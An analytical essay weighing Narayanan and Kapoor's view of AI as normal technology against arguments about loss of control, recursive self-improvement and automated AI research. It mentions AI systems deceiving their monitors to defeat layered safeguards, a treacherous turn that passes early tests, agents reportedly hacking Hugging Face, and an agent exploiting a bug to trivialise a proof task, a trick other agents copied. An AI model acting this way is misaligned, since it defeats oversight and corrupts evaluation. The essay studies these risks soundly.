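Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as how well a system solves the tasks people set it, which stays the same wherever the system runs. They define power as the ability to change the environment, which depends on what the system can reach. A model that answers questions on an isolated computer is as capable as an identical copy that controls a city's water supply, but it has far less power. Narayanan and Kapoor think warnings about AI often mix capability and power. Amodei's description of "powerful AI", for example, begins with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software, then adds ordering materials, directing experiments and giving directions to people, which they argue a system can do only if people let it.

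Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same distinction to humans. Like Grace, they attribute humanity's power mainly to accumulated knowledge and tools, not to individual intelligence. AI is one of those tools, so they compare AI with people who use it, not with unaided people. They doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use it.

This comparison works only while people add something to what the AI can do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they predict that few important tasks are like chess. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters most here, because persuasion is one of the main ways a system could use its abilities to gain power.

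Narayanan and Kapoor describe the path to disaster as two steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems more power and that power leads to a loss of human control. Yudkowsky and others who fear superintelligence think people cannot prevent the first step, so they put their hopes in aligning even very powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can stop it from turning into dangerous amounts of power. They conclude that there is no critical level of capability at which humans can no longer stay in control.

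The distinction alone does not prove that conclusion. How much danger a tiger poses depends on its cage, but a stronger animal needs a stronger cage, and some animals might be too strong for any available cage. Narayanan and Kapoor also need to show that people will have time to build adequate safeguards, that the safeguards will work on very capable systems, and that people will keep them in place.

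### Why they expect effects to come slowly

They argue that AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. In a July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described four stages, using software as the example. Models get better at writing code. Companies turn the models into products, such as coding agents. Programmers try the products and learn which ways of working suit serious software. Then firms reorganize around the technology, which Narayanan thinks takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

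Electricity followed this pattern. Factory owners at first gained little because they replaced their steam engines with electric power but left the rest of the factory as it was. They took about 40 years to take advantage of being able to send electricity wherever they needed it. They then rebuilt their factories around assembly lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been repeating doctors' diagnoses. Self-driving cars also took more than two decades to improve, because companies could not safely let large numbers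 of unreliable cars practice on public roads. By contrast, the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will usually discover a flaw while a system has little authority and can do limited damage. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, disputes their choice of past technologies as a comparison for AI. Even if the comparison is good, it describes cautious organizations, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organizational change.

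AI companies are probably another exception. They can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, without finding customers or waiting for a regulator. Anthropic reported in its filing to go public that Claude made over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. That figure does not show how much authority Claude had over the research, but it shows that a company can adopt its own product much faster than a hospital would.

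### Why they reject the comparison with nuclear weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI model changes little until people have built products with it and changed how they work. The atomic bomb, by contrast, had an immediate effect, because its use contributed to a quick end to the Second World War. People who compare AGI with the bomb expect the world to change as soon as somebody builds it, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the first country to do so would gain a decisive advantage. Hundreds of thousands of specialists know how to build AI, so knowledge spreads quickly, and in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Such a lead would matter little if the effects take decades. Bostrom's argument depends on AI improving so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive.

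Nuclear weapons also depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Governments could limit their spread by controlling it, though this still took a treaty, an inspection agency and decades of diplomacy. AI has no equivalent material. Export controls on advanced chips can slow a rival, but companies keep releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that these controls keep dangerous abilities out of general circulation for a few months at most.

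For accidents, they prefer to compare AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but not to build unsafe power stations. A country with an unsafe power station suffers much of the damage itself, and public opposition held the industry back in many countries. They expect governments to have the same reason not to let companies deploy unsafe AI.

This works less well for damage that spreads. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached much of Europe, and software that copied itself across the internet would spread further and faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, because it involves classified abilities and needs separate study. Wiener's most alarming example was a machine that decides when to push the button. The omission is serious for a theory about the authority people give to machines, because armed forces have the strongest reasons to hand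 over authority quickly.

### Safeguards outside the model

Much work on AI safety relies on alignment or on having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think both have a limited role. Requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. Reviewers may start to approve actions without checking them, or the company may lose business to a competitor with looser rules.

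Alignment has a different weakness, which they explain with phishing, the use of emails to trick people into revealing passwords. A criminal might ask a model to write a persuasive email. The request looks the same as one from a marketing department, because the rest of the plan is in other software that the model can't access. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers. They argue that email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better because these protect the victim no matter who or what wrote the message.

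They would place most safeguards between these two extremes and borrow them from engineering and computer security. For example, a water company might use an AI agent to schedule maintenance. Under the principle of least privilege, the company gives the agent only the access it needs, so it can read the sensors and book repairs but cannot change the chemical doses. Monitoring software alerts an engineer if the agent does something unusual. A circuit breaker stops all automatic changes if water quality leaves a set range, and a fail-safe returns the pumps to a preset mode. Where possible, the company also makes the agent's actions reversible.

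None of these measures requires the agent to have good goals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment is possible and does not even seem particularly hard. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have controlled it using only weekly sales figures, but the factory did nothing to hide those figures.

### An illustration with invented numbers

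A simple formula shows why Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize safeguards so much. Suppose the expected deaths per year from a system equal the number of hazardous actions it attempts that year, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop each one, times the number of deaths per failure. The numbers below are invented.

| System | Hazardous actions per year | Chance the barriers fail | Deaths per failure | Expected deaths per year |
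|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model in a closed setting | 10 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Weaker model with direct authority over infrastructure | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Strong model that can defeat its barriers | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The weaker model is ten times as dangerous as the stronger one in the closed setting, although it attempts only a tenth as many hazardous actions. A regulator who looked only at capability would focus on the less dangerous system. This example is the strongest support for the view that danger depends on deployment.

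The strong model that can defeat its barriers has the same permissions as the one in the closed setting, but it causes a thousand times as many expected deaths. It becomes more dangerous than the weaker model once the chance that its barriers fail rises above 1 in 100.

Several layers of protection help only if they do not share a weakness. Suppose the 0.001 comes from three barriers that each fail one time in ten. The chance that all three fail is 0.001 only if the failures are independent. If a system can get past all three with a single skill, such as deceiving the people who monitor it, the chance of failure could be as high as 0.1, which would raise expected deaths from 10 to 1,000.

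Small doubts about the barriers also matter a great deal. If there is a 99% chance that they work as designed and a 1% chance that the model can defeat them every time, the expected deaths are about 110 a year, more than for the weaker model. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this use of the formula, because they think probabilities of AI catastrophe are personal judgments without a solid basis. But the chance that the barriers will fail could still be significant even if we decline to estimate it.

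The dispute is therefore about whether the strength of the barriers depends on the system's ability. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the barriers mostly as something people choose. Their critics think a more capable system may get past the barriers or give people reasons to remove them. The formula also counts only deaths, so it does not measure whether people could regain control after a failure.

### Access that nobody granted

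A capable system might find a flaw in the software that confines it, steal a password, or persuade an employee to open an account. Its power would then no longer depend on what people had decided to give it. This is a real possibility, since AI agents developed by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, as The Straits Times noted.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first answer is that organizations don't give important work to systems that haven't proved themselves on less important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to stories in which an AI misunderstands an order, but not to Bostrom's treacherous turn, because a system planning such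 a turn would pass the early tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as a separate problem, important but a matter of ordinary engineering. Developers can examine the inside of a system, which a fraud investigator cannot do with a suspect, and they can use other AI systems to look for lies. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect defenses outside the model to limit the damage if a deceptive system gets through. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. However, measuring an asteroid does not change its path, while a system capable of deception may behave differently when people test it.

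On hacking, they point out that automated tools have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. The tools were freely available to criminals, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems and could repair the flaws. These tools only report flaws, though, and a person has to decide what to do next. An AI agent could find a flaw and use it straight away.

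The defenders' advantage also depends on whether they make the repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended, and that attackers had the advantage when the internet was new. At that time, fifteen-year-olds could take major shopping sites and search engines offline. The history of computer security is a reason to expect defenders to catch up, but it doesn't show that they would always get a second chance.

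### Access that people grant under pressure

People may also weaken the barriers under the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their main evidence is the self-driving car industry. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and led the industry on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators helped mainly through their power to revoke licenses.

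Narayanan and Kapoor do not think markets are always enough to ensure safety. American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies cut spending on safety when other people bore the consequences. These races to cut spending ended once regulation made the companies pay for the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same approach to work for AI, with different rules for each industry.

Proponents of this view cite social media as a counterexample to the idea that business incentives and regulation keep deployment safe. Companies competed to build feeds that recommended more content, and regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually find out whether software was at fault in a car crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done. Business incentives and regulation therefore work best when harm is quick, visible and easy to trace. A bank that let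 AI make more and more of its lending decisions might cause harm that is slow, hard to see and hard to trace.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a company could be so large that its failure would "take down civilization with it". For example, a single AI agent that ran almost every consumer device in the world might destroy data on a catastrophic scale. Bankruptcy would come too late to prevent this, so they want to keep any one company from gaining that much control. Their answer is consistent, but it makes safety depend on competition policy as well as on the safeguards around each system.

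In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan described most professional work as deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. He said AI now writes most code, but firms still need people to choose the problems and take responsibility for what they deliver. Mounk replied that firms designed around AI from the start might replace much of that human judgment. Such firms may put more pressure on older companies than existing rivals do. If they succeeded, the gradual change that Narayanan expects inside existing organizations would protect human control much less.

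AI companies describe a race that none of them can safely slow alone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about races to deploy AI than about races to develop it. But a company that uses AI to develop its next model is developing and deploying AI at the same time, without outside customers having to trust the system first.

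### The November 2026 argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand over decisions to superintelligent AI. Their disagreement is a partial test of the claim that people will withhold power from AI when they should.

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to advanced AI. They reasoned that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing disease or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. For example, they argued that if self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers, people should drive far less.

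This reasoning is a problem for the deployment view even if nobody acts on it soon. If a system is very good at its job, people have a reason to remove the barrier, even if the system never breaks through it or deceives anyone. Capability and power would still be different things, but capability would tend to lead to power.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

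Amodei replied in a post the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, but that even if they were right, people should not give up self-government for efficiency, whether to autocrats or to AI (reprinted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). He distinguished this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favors. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

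Castro noted that the leaders may differ less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. None of those she quoted defended government by AI, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that people do not accept whatever a technology makes possible. But all the companies are building products that do more work with less supervision. Amodei accused unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products.

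The distinction between governing and completing tasks may also be hard to maintain. A government could let AI assess benefit claims, then draft budgets, then decide where to send the police. Each step would hand over only a task, but together they would hand over much of the work of governing. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, Amodei thinks governments, companies, society and individuals should share the decisions about how much autonomy AI gets. Sharing these decisions would prevent any one person from handing over all control, but it might not stop many people from each handing over a little.

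Competition is also part of the argument. Amodei said in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracies if their adversaries deployed them first. So even a leader who firmly opposes government by AI might let machines kill under enough pressure. Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* quotes Wang as writing that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. In December, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who also opposes handing control to AI, wrote that "‘Handover is not the plan’ is not a plan", because very strong forces would push toward a handover.

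Companies' actions are better evidence than their leaders' statements. Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say where the limit should be. OpenAI aims to have AI do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, alongside its own researchers, according to its *Built for broad benefit*. In September 2026, the company reported that people still set its research priorities and decided whether to deploy systems. More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026).

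These figures show that people are still involved, but not why. OpenAI's researchers may step in because the company wants them to keep control, or because the agents still get stuck. If the agents stopped needing help and the researchers kept checking their work at the same rate, that would be much stronger evidence that people can withhold power from a system that no longer needs them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's position in 2026

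The May 2026 essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought that its risks in hacking and biology justified extraordinary government action. Since slow adoption does not hold back attackers, Narayanan and Kapoor instead base their case about misuse on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification. They see the US controls on chip exports as modest, and they accept that early testing of new models, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few organizations. To enforce it, governments would need to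 restrict open-weight models and license new releases, and a breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat the effort.

Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents whatever the source. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, pay experts to find flaws in the software that hospitals use, and help power companies test their defenses. Most of this would be useful even if AI proved less dangerous than people fear.

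Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other advice could backfire if they are wrong about superintelligence. They want AI to be widely available, including through open-weight models, because they fear concentrated power. They acknowledged in 2025 that wide availability might make a superintelligence harder to control. Central control would help contain a superintelligence but give a few companies or officials enormous influence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this conflict inescapable, so they advise governments to pursue openness cautiously and be ready to change course.

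They also explain why governments neglect resilience. It requires passing legislation, spending money and coordinating many agencies, and they think the US government is bad at all three. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. This weakens their case that drastic measures are unnecessary, because the defenses they rely on instead depend on institutions that they do not expect to act quickly.

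Their biggest qualification concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI, which then does the same. In the September 2025 guide, they argued that many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so it could not overcome them by improving its own design. For example, an AI that does research faster still has to wait for a clinical trial or a building permit. But they added in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan included the exception in his main claim, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

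Narayanan said he was not losing much sleep over that possibility, and he argued that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. That argument is about jobs and does not settle whether people could keep control of systems that were improving faster than anyone could test them. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had already called for early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. Such a system would have to measure what AI can do, so even on their view people should watch for at least one ability before anyone deploys an AI that has it.

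## Is there a point at which AI progress becomes sudden?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, though they allow that recursive self-improvement could prove them wrong. A threshold matters most if AI's abilities, or their effects on the world, jump at it. If superintelligence arrived in a jump, people could learn little about it from the systems just below it, which would make the first-try argument much stronger. If ability rose steadily, the last system below the threshold would be almost as dangerous as the first one above it.

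Progress can surprise people in two ways. It can jump, when a new system is far better than the one before it, or accelerate, when each system is only a little better than the last but arrives sooner and sooner. Good's intelligence explosion is an acceleration, and researchers now study it with models from the economics of innovation.

### A model of AI improving AI

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these models. Its authors include Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's Pachocki. The key quantity is r, the number of times AI's ability doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research on AI, doubling its ability in effect doubles the research workforce, because the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers or each one gets twice as much done.

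In the simplest case, the speed of progress is proportional to A^r, where A is ability. Each doubling has to add twice as much ability as the previous one, but the larger workforce adds it 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1-r), times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
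| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 12 months | 9.7 months |
| Third doubling | 18.2 months | 12 months | 7.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 12 months | 1.8 months |
| First ten doublings together | 363 months | 120 months | 56 months |

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last, so progress slows. At r = 1.3, each takes about 19% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings, including the first, would fit into about 64 months. Infinite ability is impossible, so r must fall below 1 before then.

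Ability doesn't jump even in the fast case (r = 1.3), where the second doubling takes only about ten weeks less than the first. But an acceleration can be as surprising as a jump. In this case, ability doubles once in the first year and about six times between month 50 and month 60.

In this model, as in Good's argument, progress accelerates once AI is skilled at designing AI, not once it reaches general intelligence, provided r is above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, note that some analysts therefore treat AI able to automate AI research as the critical threshold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adds an initial speed-up to the model, which is how much faster software improves as soon as companies deploy such a system. A large initial speed-up would be the closest thing to a real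 jump, but the speed-up would be smaller if companies had already automated most of the work piece by piece.

### Current estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from past research in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges include values below 1, and one runs from about 0.4 to 2.7.

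Chan and colleagues used the averages to calculate how fast progress would be after full automation. Better software has recently halved the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability every 4.5 months, so they assumed the first halving would take that long. Each later halving would take about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times faster than it is today.

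The estimates may be too high, because computing power grew quickly during the years they cover. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have depended on more chips, and AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips could not repeat it. The estimates may also be too low, because most of them ignore improvements that developers make after the initial training, such as teaching a model to use tools. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers in each field, which could make their estimates too high or too low.

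In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI already speeds up its own development enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that raising the index by one point takes algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient, so each point must make AI research at least 15% more productive to sustain an acceleration. Since coding agents appeared, they estimate, each point has made research about 9% more productive, and they think this gain is increasing.

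At 9%, AI speeds up research, but progress would still slow down if companies stopped adding people and chips. The estimates of r above 1 describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research, so they are consistent with this. The 9% figure is rough because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in one survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic staff reported about 4 times.

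### What the simple model leaves out

The model's most important omission is computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one benchmark, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on each research task of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could generate enough tokens to do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

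Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If 20 million AI systems doing research had to share the chips that now serve a few thousand people, most would be waiting for results. They might learn to get reliable answers from smaller experiments. But if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say nobody has enough data to tell.

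Training takes time as well, and a large run can last three months or more. If no doubling could take less than three months, progress at r = 1.3 would reach that limit with the eighth doubling, after about four years. Ability would then grow 16-fold a year, compared with twofold in the first year, but the growth rate would stop rising.

Some research may also be hard to automate. For example, half of the computing in a training run might go to a process that AI can optimize, and the other half to one that it cannot. Even if AI eliminated the first half, the run would still need half as much computing as before, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI can also improve the remaining part.

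The last omission is data. Companies are running out of new internet text, but in mathematics and programming a model can produce its own attempts and learn from the ones that work. Biology is slower because someone has to run the experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish an acceleration in the narrow skills that improve algorithms from one in the broad abilities that affect the economy. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous. Hacking, like programming, gives quick feedback because an attack either works or doesn't, so AI's hacking ability could accelerate long before AI became good at running a hospital.

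### How often technology jumps

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page by AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Chess programs, for example, gained a little over five years' worth of progress at once in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about. When AI Impacts published the page, it had verified about five and had not finished its historical survey. The page excludes cases where a measure starts from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new model, because the first one is always an infinite improvement.

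AI Impacts then looked for reasons why AGI might be an exception. One is that a developer can run many copies of a system as soon as the system is trained, which is also the basis of Karnofsky's population argument. AI Impacts replied that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers at once, but it replaces players that are only slightly worse. Likewise, millions of copies of a new AI system would cause a jump only if the previous system, which also ran in millions of copies, was much worse.

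Another reason to expect sudden progress is that humans accomplish far more than chimpanzees, even though the two species separated recently in evolutionary time. AI Impacts answered that humans may owe their success to shared knowledge, as Grace also argued, and that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to do well, such as physics. A developer who deliberately aimed at those skills might pass through many intermediate stages.

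It also considered feedback loops, and noted that even an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a jump, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. It found the argument from feedback loops unconvincing because such loops are common and rarely dominate, but said that numerical models showing very fast growth would make the argument strong. The estimates of r are evidence of this kind, though uncertain. The historical record therefore gives good reason to doubt a jump but much less reason to doubt an acceleration.

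The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no sign of a jump either. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that scores have risen steadily, by about 4.5 points each time the computing power used for training doubled, across many orders of magnitude. The evidence is weaker for models released since 2024, because outsiders know little about how much computing power went into them. AI Impacts thought a decisive strategic advantage would probably require a large jump, and this trend does not contain one. However, the index doesn't cover models that companies keep to themselves, and companies would use those models first in their own research.

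### Google DeepMind's four routes

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind first released in June 2026, examines how AI might develop after it reaches roughly the level of a typical human. To illustrate their standard for superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, and perhaps ten times faster.

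They describe four routes to this level, which could operate at the same time. Developers could keep adding computing power and data, or they could discover a fundamentally better method. Many human-level systems could work together, as people do in a company or a market. Or AI could speed up its own development. Only the last depends on self-improvement, and only the discovery of a new method is likely to produce an unforeseeable jump.

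Much of their forecast depends on what they call effective computing power. Each year, hardware performance for the same money grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Together these multiply to about 11, which they round down to 10. They use this to answer the objection that research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If the number of AI researchers a company could run grew tenfold a year, it would increase 18-fold in about 15 months.

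They also list seven possible bottlenecks. AI companies could run short of data or money, further research could become too difficult, or neural networks could turn out to be the wrong approach. Governments or the public could insist on slowing down. AI that learned from human writing might be unable to form new concepts. They doubt, for example, that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity.

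The remaining bottleneck is evaluation. Once AI outperforms every expert, nobody can easily tell whether the next system is better still, and an automatic test may reward systems for exploiting its flaws. In one experiment, AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Self-improvement that relied on a faulty test could stall or produce systems that were good only at cheating.

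Genewein and colleagues tentatively expect AI either to stall before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. They do not rule out an intelligence explosion, which would make the transition much faster. If progress keeps accelerating, they think it may bring a series of major changes across science and technology rather than one great change when AGI arrives. This counts against treating AGI as a single event, but a rapid series of changes could leave people as little time to respond as one large change. They also assume for the purposes of the report that researchers will solve alignment well enough, so their forecast of a smooth transition covers only what AI will be able to do.

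### What AI can do in AI research

AI companies have automated a growing share of their research. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubled about every seven months until 2024 and has doubled about every three months since. If this continued, by mid-2028 AI could complete projects that take an expert several months.

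AI is especially good at research when it can measure success. Chan and colleagues cite an April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, in which AI agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a stronger model with supervision from a weaker one. The agents outperformed human researchers in a limited comparison. A program scored each attempt by testing the resulting model, so the agents could keep whatever worked.

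*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) tested research without such a measure. The Princeton-led team, which includes Narayanan, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

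The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like the human researchers' but dropped those ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets. They had other AI systems review their drafts, and these systems pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

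This is useful evidence, but it comes from only two projects. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The results also support a position that Narayanan and Kapoor have taken publicly. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the test needs repeating. It is still a better test than counting the AI-written papers that pass peer review, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review is also inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice given the same submissions to two separate committees, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

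AI agents seem particularly weak at judging when to abandon an idea. In the Princeton test, both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, then kept to the same basic approach even though their AI reviewers never recommended accepting a draft. However, Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI was better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. Choosing among listed options may be easier than noticing, partway through a project, that none of them will work.

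Poor judgment about which ideas to test matters more when experiments need a lot of computing power. If, to use invented numbers, one in five of an expert's ideas works and one in fifty of an AI's does, the AI needs ten times as many experiments for each success. That hardly matters if an experiment takes a minute on one chip, because the AI can try everything, but it matters a great deal if each one takes a thousand chips for a week. The simple model leaves out both poor judgment and limited computing power, which together could slow progress much more than either would alone.

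### Great mathematics, uneven ability

AI has made its most dramatic advances in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released together. They also mention a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' speed advantage. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof and many of the manuscripts are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

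AI systems can settle such problems and still fail at open-ended research, which should surprise anyone who expected AI to reach expert level in every field at about the same time. One reason for the gap is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a computer can make thousands of attempts and keep any that succeed. Genewein and colleagues suggest another reason. They think AI has so far mostly explored ideas that people had already laid out, and that superintelligence may also have to invent new ways of thinking, as physicists did with quantum theory.

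AI research includes both kinds of work. Making a model run faster resembles proving a theorem, because a computer can test the result in minutes. Deciding which new method to test with a month of computing is more like the open-ended questions in the Princeton test. If most progress comes from work that computers can check, AI could accelerate its own development while remaining poor at judgment. If progress depends on a few good decisions about what to try, people would still limit how fast AI develops.

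### Forecasts

Chan and colleagues think AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. Several of them work at companies trying to do this, so they can see the progress from inside but also have a stake in it. They treat an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility but give no probability for it.

Genewein and colleagues think it is hard to dismiss the possibility that AI will pass AGI and reach superintelligence within the next decade or two.

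The two forecasts are compatible because limited computing power or slow experiments could delay superintelligence even after AI research is automated. Both forecasts are judgments, not measurements. How long it would take to get from automated research to superintelligence depends largely on whether success on problems with checkable answers will carry over to other work, which researchers can test.

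### Measurements that would settle the question

The most direct test would measure how much AI research speeds up with more researchers but the same number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly vary each team's staff and computing, then compare the teams' progress. Since this would be expensive, they also propose using AI workers in place of some staff, or asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the researchers alone made little difference, better software could not cause an explosion in AI progress by itself.

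Companies could also publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI that does research. No outside data exist on the AI share. With better measurements of how much each new model adds to research productivity, economists could track whether the gain per index point was moving from 9% toward 15%.

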